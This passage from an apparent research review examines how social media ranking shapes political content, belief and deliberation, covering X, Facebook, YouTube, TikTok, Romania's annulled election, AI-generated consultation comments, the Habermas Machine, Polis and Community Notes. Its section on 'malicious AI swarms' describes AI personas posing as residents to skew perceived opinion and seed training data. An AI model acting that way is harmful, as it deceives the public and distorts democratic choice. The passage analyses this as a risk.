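Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets in random order, without seeing which feed a tweet came from. The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations.

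| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Tweet is strongly partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader feels better about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
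| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly better overall, but liked its political choices less. These ratings make it unlikely that the ranking's political tweets were angrier because users wanted angrier tweets than the accounts they followed supplied and had no way to ask for them.

The researchers also re-sorted each person's tweets by how much that person had said they wanted to see them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Giving people the tweets they ask for could therefore mean they hear less from people they disagree with. But each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by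 the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents among them.

Other work confirms that wishes and behaviour diverge, but gives less evidence of how often. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who wanted reliable news yet often engaged with unreliable posts. They had excluded four people who showed no such gap, so the interviews can't show how common it is. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, re-ranked people's X feeds by values the users chose themselves. The correlation between the new order and X's was only 0.06. Alphabetical order would probably give a similar figure, so the result shows that X's order is unrelated to those values, not that it works against them.

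### Misinformation and the ranking formula

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, studied X's published code instead of its live feed. They rebuilt the 2023 ranking system, trained their version on tweets about the 2024 election, and simulated how posts would spread under different formulas. Tweets counted as low-credibility if they linked to sites on a list of unreliable publishers and high-credibility if they linked to selected mainstream news outlets. Only 2.2% of the tweets fell into either group.

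Mainstream news got more views than low-credibility content in the paper's data, despite what the title suggests. Low-credibility tweets received 20.6% of the views that went to labelled original posts, and averaged about a third as many views each as high-credibility ones. Li and Gao argue that low-credibility tweets still get more exposure than they would if the formula required replies. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on a low-credibility tweet and 46% on a high-credibility one. X adds its engagement predictions together, so likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies.

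Li and Gao tested a rule that lowers a post's score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. In the simulation, it cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by up to 8%. They also tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and about three-quarters of them helped low-credibility posts. X reduced the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5 in 2026, but this made no significant difference in the simulation.

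The rule counts a reply as a sign of thought, but Epstein and colleagues suspect that many replies are signs of anger. In the first section's example of two posts about the parking charge, a reply weight of 13.5 means that predicted replies add 0.27 to the explanation's score and 1.35 to the accusation's. A rule that required predicted replies to add at least 1 would hold back the explanation and let the accusation through.

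Li and Gao's own checks also suggest that their rule doesn't favour true claims, though it may favour established publishers. The rule did not single out tweets that a language model had rated as misleading. Tweets that carried Community Notes, the corrections X's users write, relied less on likes and reposts than similar tweets did, so the rule would demote them slightly less.

### YouTube and TikTok

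Worries about YouTube centre on the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations lead a viewer to steadily more extreme videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) traces the idea to Zeynep Tufekci, who suggested in 2018 that YouTube did this to keep people watching. In 2020, a large audit by Ribeiro and colleagues found chains of recommendations that led to extremist channels. The audit showed that viewers could follow such a path but did not measure how many did.

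Later audits found much less movement towards extremes. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 test accounts for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, but the recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed them. However, a growing share came from conspiracy channels and other problematic sources, especially for right-leaning accounts, which an audit that measured only how far left or right the videos were would have missed.

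Test accounts follow fixed rules, so studies of real users are a useful check. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) found that users were in mild echo chambers, driven mainly by their own behaviour. A researcher interviewed by The Markup said that about 3% of participants in one study received recommendations that became both narrower and more extreme during the task. On a platform as large as YouTube, even that small share could be a great many people.

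A study of 1,181 people who shared their browsing data in 2020 found that most of those who saw extremist videos already leaned towards such views, according to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. The researchers thought YouTube's 2019 changes to its recommender might explain why they saw so few rabbit holes, so the earlier warnings may have been right about the older system. Ribeiro, whose audit had found the paths to extremist channels, later worked on a study that pointed to users' own choices. He concluded, according to Reason, that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically do.

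The best evidence about TikTok points to a partisan tilt. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul, 2025) reports 323 experiments with test accounts set up in Texas, New York and Georgia. The researchers trained the accounts on partisan videos, then recorded about 394,000 videos that TikTok recommended. The tilt towards Republican content appeared in all three states and came mainly from videos attacking the other party. It remained after the researchers accounted for each video's likes, views, shares and comments.

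Because test accounts have no opinions, the tilt can't come from the account holders' tastes. But TikTok's model also learns from the behaviour of millions of real users, which could produce a tilt without anyone at the company intending one. A partisan tilt is different from a rabbit hole, since a feed can favour one party for months without its videos becoming more extreme.

### From what feeds show to what people believe

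A large promotion effect can mean very little extra exposure. If a ranking doubles the share of conspiracy posts from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, someone who reads 100 posts a day sees about one more conspiracy post every ten days. An audit would record the same doubling whether she scrolls past the post, already agrees with it, or replies that it is nonsense.

In 2023, participants in the study by Milli and colleagues said that tweets from Twitter's ranked feed made them feel worse about their political opponents. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, a few months later, found no effect on affective polarization, so a brief reaction to a tweet need not become a lasting attitude. But participants' opinions in that experiment did shift to the right on several issues, which suggests that opinions can change even when the difference in content is small.

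Experiments on other platforms also found that changing what people see had little measurable effect on their attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports this for YouTube. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure to sources of repeated misinformation by about 70% for several months, with no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes. Most users had seen little of this material to begin with.

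The strongest contrary evidence on false beliefs comes from two panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026) reports both studies, one following Americans during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Every two weeks in the election panel and every month in the COVID-19 panel, the researchers picked true and false stories that had recently attracted heavy engagement and asked participants which were true. Tracking software recorded how much time 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the COVID-19 panel spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

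Participants scored about 0.75 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores did not fall significantly with greater use of any of the four platforms, even among people who called a platform their main source of news. People who reported using YouTube more scored slightly higher in both panels, and in the COVID-19 panel so did people who reported using Twitter more. These links disappeared when the researchers used the tracking data instead of self-reports.

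These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that time on social media broadly weakens people's grasp of the facts. But the panels weren't experiments, and everyone tracked had volunteered for it. In the 2020 experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, which Li, Bond and colleagues also discuss, those who left knew less about the news but became somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones.

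Time spent is also a crude measure, because an hour of cooking videos counts the same as an hour of election rumours. The panels measured belief in widely shared stories, so they don't rule out changes in political priorities like those Gauthier and colleagues found. They could also miss harm to a small group. Exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram was highly concentrated in 2020, and an average over a thousand people can hide effects on the few who saw the most.

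## Evidence from elections, parties and public consultations

A ranking can affect politics through its effect on people who write posts, even if it barely affects those who read them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that as writers adapt to a ranking, they gradually change the messages available to everyone. An experiment that compares a ranked feed with a chronological one, as those on Facebook and X did, would miss this change because both groups in the experiment are exposed to it.

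Clementson's article is a commentary, but its argument implies the testable prediction that people will post more of whatever has earned them reactions.

### Learning from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this with 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish, and checked whether reactions to a user's outraged tweets on one day predicted how much outrage she expressed on the next. If a user who usually gets 5 likes and shares per tweet gets 10 when she expresses outrage, their model predicts that she will express 2–3% more outrage the next day she tweets.

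The effect was small, and smaller still among people who had been tweeting for longer, who may already have learned what their followers like. The tweets alone can't prove that the likes caused the outrage, but Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter, and positive feedback again led to more outrage. Users copied the people around them too. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, they responded less to the likes they received. Changing the rewards might therefore do little in a community that is already angry.

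According to evidence reviewed in *From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026), users also quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes even when they are inaccurate, and sharing such posts can become a habit.

Politicians have more to gain from attention than most users. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress from 0 to 100 for how likely a reader was to find them rude. The average rose 23%, from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. About three-quarters of the yearly rise remained when the researchers followed the same politicians over time, so ruder newcomers explain only part of it. Incivility did not rise in speeches in Congress or in presidential debates.

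Frimer and colleagues tested whether politicians were learning from rewards by comparing each politician's last 50 tweets with the next 50. When rude tweets had done unusually well in the first batch, the second batch tended to be ruder. The rewards came before the ruder tweets, but something else could have caused both. A bitter fight over a court nomination, for example, could make followers keener on insults and also make the politician angrier for weeks. The rise in rudeness was steepest among liberal Democrats, and their reactions to Donald Trump explained most of the difference between the parties. Dolan (2026), in *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds*, reports a similar pattern for anger. Rewards from followers are probably one cause among several.

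It is harder to establish how much the ranking is to blame. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016. The researchers estimate that an extremely rude tweet got about twice as many retweets as an extremely polite one in 2009, and nearly 15 times as many by 2019. The ranking may have widened the gap, but followers were already retweeting rude tweets more than polite ones before it existed.

Those multiples compare tweets at opposite ends of the scale, and few politicians write either kind. In *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, Motte (2025) makes a more realistic comparison between tweets that the same member of Congress posted in the same week, adjusting for topic and for how critical each tweet was. Toxic tweets got about 17% more likes, or roughly 130 extra on a typical tweet. Politicians who were already among the more toxic got no extra likes from further insults. This limits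 the feedback loop because the reward shrinks as insults become routine, though Motte notes that these politicians continue anyway and may have other reasons to.

### Whether likes represent voters

In a democracy, politicians are supposed to respond to the public. *How Politicians Learn from Citizens’ Feedback*, by Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens, studies 1.5 million tweets by Spanish members of parliament and models the politicians as paying more attention to issues that earn them likes and retweets. This feedback comes from whoever saw the post and cared enough to react, not from a fair sample of voters, so it can't be read as a continuous opinion poll.

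*Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* found that, among 6,135 tweets by US senators, those that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than those that engaged with them constructively. When asked, a broader group of Americans preferred the constructive tweets, if they had a preference at all. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) calls this gap between online rewards and voters' wishes the "social media feedback mirage".

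Rude tweets can seem better liked than they are, partly because, like the accusation in the parking example, they can collect more likes by reaching more people. Frimer and colleagues found this pattern in tweets by members of Congress. Rude tweets got more likes in total but fewer per retweet, and a separate panel of readers tended to think less of the tweets with the most likes.

Evidence is mixed on whether politicians who misread the likes lose votes. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes research in which Trump and Joe Biden gained fewer new followers after their ruder days. Motte looked at surveys of voting intentions around days when members of the House of Representatives were exceptionally toxic. Support for them rose by 2.4 percentage points over the following week, then returned to its earlier level. Their own side became keener to vote for them, while strong opponents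 became less likely to do so. The rise occurred among people who got their political news only from social media, but not among those who got it only from television.

Both results could be right, because attacks can rally existing supporters for a few days without attracting new ones. A week of extra support matters a good deal just before an election but little in an off year.

Rewards can also encourage politicians to talk to the other side. *From Attention to Dialogue* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) followed 3,287 American state legislators in 2020 and 2021. After a cross-party post drew an unusually strong response, Republicans mentioned people from the other side 2.2% more often in later weeks, and Democrats 1.3% more often. Their later cross-party posts also contained slightly more causal reasoning and more subjective language. Biswas and Lin treat these as signs of constructive discussion,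 but that is a generous reading, since partisan attacks such as "crime rose because of your party" also use causal reasoning.

Their results also show that the effect of incivility depends on the setting. Incivility earned Republicans 18% more engagement when they replied to someone from the other side, but rude mentions reduced engagement for both parties. *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators, study finds* (Lin, 2025) describes another partisan difference in what gains visibility. The loop seems to reinforce whatever an audience rewards, so a platform that changes which reactions count, as Facebook did in 2018, could change what politicians write.

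### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that its News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. According to leaked documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and it feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

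Facebook called its new goal "meaningful social interactions". An internal points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved knew each other. The table applies the points, without the multipliers, to two invented posts by a political party.

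| Reaction | Points each | Post about bus routes | Post attacking a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 300 | 60 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Substantial comments | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| Total reactions | | 314 | 150 |
| Total points | | 470 | 1,510 |

The attack gets three times as many points as the post about buses, with half as many reactions. An angry face earns 5 points, the same as a heart. Facebook valued emoji above likes because it thought they showed a stronger emotional response, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The points were only part of the ranking, which weighed at least 10,000 pieces of data for each decision, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

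Publishers noticed the change within months. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive material was now doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He cited a BuzzFeed list about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking it or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

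In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that political parties were also adapting to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative as a result. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. According to a memo quoted by CBS News, some of the parties that had turned negative worried about the long-term effects on democracy. But Polskie Radio cites a Facebook employee who said that extremist parties in several countries celebrated how well provocation now worked.

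According to the documents, some European parties said they had also shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. If they did, the ranking changed the options voters had, which matters more for collective choice than a change of tone. This claim has the least published detail, since the documents name neither the parties nor the policies.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any system that optimises for something and the company had a team working to limit this. Neither reply contradicts the claim that the new weights made attacks more rewarding.

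The leak is good evidence of what Facebook's staff heard and believed, but weaker evidence of what parties did. The Polish account relies on conversations with political operatives, who may have welcomed an excuse for a nasty campaign. The party's own team decided what counted as "negative". In Spain, an outside firm counted 43% more insults and threats on public political pages, but its count began after the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence and before the ranking changed.

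In studies of campaign material, however, most messages were not negative. In *Attacking Each Other, Attacking Europe*, Holtz-Bacha and Johansson (2022) found that 14% of campaign messages in the 2019 European Parliament election were negative, a smaller share than in 2014. On Facebook, party posts in twelve European countries became more negative between those elections, but attacks on opponents still made up less than a tenth of the total. Baranowski, Ceron and colleagues (2022) examined 8,153 party posts from the 2019 campaign and found that negative ones were in the minority but attracted more shares. So the incentive the parties described was probably real, but most of them responded to it far less than the Polish party did.

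Researchers who compared local party groups in the United States found that Republican groups pulled ahead in engagement from late 2018, although Democratic groups posted more. Here too, the researchers could not tell what had caused the change without the algorithm itself, one of them said, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Theory gives some support to the suspicion that the algorithm was responsible. In the mathematical model in *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, giving likes and reshares more weight amplifies misinformation.

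Facebook's own tests provide more direct evidence. Part of the new formula boosted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to testing the wider change but would not launch it if it reduced interaction much, according to an internal memo.

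The company later reversed much of the policy. By September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, and in August 2021 Facebook said it was putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes further cuts to civic content. If the 2018 weights made parties more negative, their posts should have become more positive once the weights fell. The parties' old posts from Poland and Spain could show whether this happened, and would be better evidence than the parties' own explanations.

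### Romania's annulled election

The parties that complained to Facebook adapted to its ranking openly, using their own accounts. A campaign can also feed a ranking false signals by secretly paying people to post or by using fake accounts to pose as ordinary voters. Romania's 2024 presidential election is the best-known case in which a court treated such methods as grounds for cancelling a vote.

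On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been far behind in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending and had done much of his campaigning on TikTok. On 4 December the president released summaries of intelligence documents that described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them reportedly dated from 2016 and had done little since. According to the summaries, one TikTok user had also paid about $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu.

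Two days later, just before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It found that the campaign had used digital technologies and AI without transparency, in breach of electoral law, and had relied on undeclared money. The court held that these practices had distorted voters' choices and given the candidates unequal chances. It did not estimate how many votes the TikTok campaign had changed.

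Several parts of the story remain in dispute. The intelligence summaries compared the methods to Russian operations elsewhere but included no public proof that Russia had directed this one. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him. The party said others had hijacked the campaign. According to documents that a US congressional committee published in 2026, TikTok told the European Commission it had found no coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

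Even if every allegation were true, it would leave open how much of Georgescu's reach came from the organised campaign and how much from TikTok's ranking. The two would have worked together, roughly like this:

paid posts and coordinated comments → higher predicted engagement → more ordinary viewers → real reactions → more reach

Suppose fake accounts give a video its first 10,000 comments, TikTok then shows it to a million people, and 50,000 of them react. Most of the reactions are real, but the video might never have reached those people without the fake ones. TikTok could estimate the campaign's effect on the video's reach by rerunning its ranking without the suspect accounts' reactions. To estimate the effect of the ranking itself, it would have to rank the same videos, with the same reactions, by a different rule. Neither calculation would measure how many viewers changed their vote.

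The repeat election suggests that Georgescu's support wasn't simply manufactured. Officials barred him from standing, but George Simion, a nationalist who had backed him, won about 41% in the first round in May 2025 before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan. Anger at the annulment may have helped Simion, as may the attention Georgescu's campaign had already brought to their shared ideas. Still, many Romanians voted for a similar candidate after months of publicity about the alleged manipulation.

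The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. It is examining whether the company properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections from its recommender system, including coordinated manipulation, and from its policies on political advertising and paid political content. A year later, the Commission had published no findings on whether TikTok broke the law.

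### Public consultations

Elections limit each person to one vote. In a public consultation, where a government agency invites comments on a proposed rule, anyone can usually send as many comments as they like. Officials are supposed to weigh the arguments, not count supporters, but a large number of comments can still look like public demand.

People were flooding public consultations with fake comments before modern chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A pro-repeal campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A college student who supported net neutrality had used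 simple software to submit 7.7 million more under invented names.

AI makes such comments harder to spot because each can have its own wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received. People he tested did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss did this as a demonstration, and afterwards he told the agency and withdrew the comments.

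In 2025 Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules to phase out gas heaters, and its board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a campaign had generated the comments through a platform that advertises its use of AI. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had written nothing. The vote was close enough that the comments could have affected the result, but board members also faced ordinary lobbying, and many of the senders may really have opposed the rules.

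Checking identities would stop comments in stolen or invented names, but officials could still misjudge what the public wants. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a consultation in which every comment is legitimate and comes from a real person who uses AI to write. Officials have often taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject, but such letters are no longer good evidence of either when anyone can produce one in seconds. This scenario is a forecast about consultations in general, whereas the recorded cases involve false identities or a few organised campaigns.

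AI could also help people who struggle with official language to submit comments. A resident who has a good objection to a parking charge but writes poor English might be heard for the first time. An agency that rejected every comment written with AI would reject this resident's objection along with the fake ones.

### Coordinated AI personas

The most ambitious forecast concerns AI systems that pose as whole groups of people. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* of "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-run personas that keep stable identities, remember past conversations and work together towards a goal. Older bot networks mostly repeated prepared messages. A swarm could join an online community, chat about everyday matters, and pursue a political aim through a feedback loop, testing which arguments get a response and spreading the successful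 ones among its members.

Such a swarm could mislead people without persuading anyone directly. Suppose 200 residents discuss the parking charge in a local forum, and 90 of them (45%) support it. If fifty AI personas join and all speak in favour, support appears to rise to 140 out of 250 (56%), although no resident has changed their mind. Opponents who think they are in the minority may stop arguing, and a councillor who reads the forum may conclude that the charge is popular. Schroeder and colleagues also worry that swarms could fill the web with text meant to train later chatbots, which would then repeat it to people who had never visited the forum.

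Recorded uses of AI in elections have mostly been simpler than this. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and urged them to save their vote for November instead of voting in the primary. The calls relied on one convincing fake and made a claim that voters could check, so journalists and officials could correct it publicly. Fifty personas who say they like the parking charge mislead people only about how many others hold that view, so a correction would have to show that the personas weren't people.

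The warning draws on abilities that AI systems already have, such as holding a persuasive conversation and working in teams. It is less certain that a swarm could build trust for months without detection, or that people would give much weight to strangers' opinions. An experiment could test the second point by telling some residents that some of the forum's members are artificial, asking them to estimate how many of their real neighbours support the charge, and comparing their estimates with those of residents who weren't told.

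## Trials of AI designed to improve public deliberation

Language models can flood a public consultation with comments, but they can also read and summarise those comments. Several research teams have therefore asked whether AI could help citizens reason together, which is hard to organise for large groups. A referendum includes everyone but may involve little discussion. A citizens' assembly brings randomly chosen residents together to study an issue, but it typically has only 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues.

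### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It acts as a mediator that deals with each person privately, so participants never talk to each other directly. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five people. A discussion of one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

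1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the candidates. The software combines these predictions as if counting a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading statements.
4. The participants rank those statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
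5. The software uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group ranks these too.

The trials involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, the researchers picked one member at random to act as mediator, with instructions and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, and the software drafts its statements in seconds. The human mediators weren't professionals, and the comparison left out the critique stage, so it shows only that the software drafts slightly better statements than a motivated amateur.

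In the main experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they simply liked whatever came after more effort, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the software ignored some of them. Statements that used the critiques still ranked higher.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. Agreement didn't rise among people who only read each other's opinions, but it seemed to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

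The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and several other traits. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The shift on asylum would reverse the result of a vote, and it was far larger than the shifts in the feed experiments. But participants answered the surveys immediately before and after each session, and opinions that changed in conversations with chatbots mostly drifted back within months.

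### Polis in Taiwan

Polis, an older tool, can work without a language model. Participants can submit short statements, and the others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply, which leaves little room for insults. The software groups people who vote similarly and highlights statements that have support in every group.

To do this, Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement together, with a small adjustment when few people have voted. In the invented example below, 900 people belong to one group and 100 to another.

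| Statement about the parking charge | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drivers should pay for the space they use" | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| "Any charge should fund better buses" | 75% | 70% | 74.5% | 0.53 |

The statement about drivers would win a simple vote, but the one about buses scores higher because both groups like it.

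In 2015 vTaiwan, a project run by volunteers with government support, used Polis to discuss how Taiwan should regulate Uber. Participants' votes split them into two groups, one friendlier to Uber and the other to the taxi industry. To do well, a statement had to be acceptable to both groups, such as a demand for passenger insurance. The government drew on the results when it wrote new rules for the industry. However, the participants had chosen to take part, so they weren't a representative sample of the population.

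*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, points out that Polis handles votes better than reasons. Two people can agree that a charge should fund buses, although one wants fewer cars and the other expects that condition to prevent the charge from being adopted. More recent projects combine voting with language models. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, a 2025 paper, describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The project looked for statements with support on both sides, partly by using the formula behind X's Community Notes. Peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground, so other Israelis and Palestinians might agree on much less.

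### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system uses bridging to choose which notes everyone sees, whereas the feed experiments used it to choose posts. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who built the system at Twitter, explain that it predicts each rating as

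predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a single line. The software estimates these positions from who has agreed with whom in the past, without being given anyone's politics, yet they closely match left and right. iₙ is the note's helpfulness beyond what viewpoint and generosity explain. X displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

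Suppose μ is 0.4, no rater is unusually generous, and 90% of raters lean left. Left-leaning raters are at −1 and right-leaning raters are at +1. With enough ratings, three invented notes would score roughly as follows.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | iₙ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 95% | 25% | 88% | 0.20 | No |
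| Broadly accepted | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 0.43 | Yes |
| Rated only by the left | 100% | No ratings | 100% | 0.10 | No |

Twitter's earlier rule displayed any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so it would have displayed all three. The partisan note fails under the formula because its viewpoint explains most of its support.

The note rated only by the left is harder to judge, since its perfect ratings could come from helpfulness or from shared politics. The software penalises large values of iₙ (helpfulness) five times as heavily as large values of fₙ (viewpoint), so it attributes as much as it can to politics. The note's ratings are 0.6 above the overall average, and the formula attributes 0.5 of this to viewpoint and 0.1 to helpfulness.

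X's formula for scoring notes still accounts for only one division among raters, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), so it can miss other kinds of one-sidedness. If most raters drive, and drivers are spread evenly between left and right, a note that pleases drivers but angers everyone else could still pass.

### Reach and effects

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that X had displayed only 10% of 437,396 notes written up to mid-2024. Of those displayed, 30% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note appeared, it attracted many more ratings. People who usually agreed with its writer tended to support it, and people who usually disagreed tended to vote it down. Notes on political and health posts were especially likely to disappear. Some notes may have been removed for good reason, but the analysis suggests that this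 polarised voting accounts for a substantial part of the losses.

The notes that do appear have clear effects. In Twitter's own survey experiment, people who saw a note chosen by the formula were 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In tests on the live site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Other researchers later found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Another team checked a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% entirely accurate.

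A note can only reduce reposts made after it appears. If a post has already had 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, a 46% cut in the rest prevents only about 9% of the total. Notes therefore need to appear quickly, which is one reason X invited AI to write them.

Outsiders know this much about Community Notes because X publishes the system's formula and ratings. Meta and TikTok have started similar programmes but had not published their formulas or ratings, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

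### When AI began writing notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes while only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025. A year later it was displaying 86% more notes a day, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. In June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the displayed notes. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time.

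Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work, but their figures suggest that AI also replaced some of it. If X displayed 100 notes a day before the change and 186 afterwards, and its own AI still wrote 52% of them, people would have written at most 89, a fall of at least 11%. However, the growth figure and the 52% come from different months, and volunteers may have stopped contributing for other reasons. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* warns that the choice of topics and languages now reflects how a handful of AI writers work.

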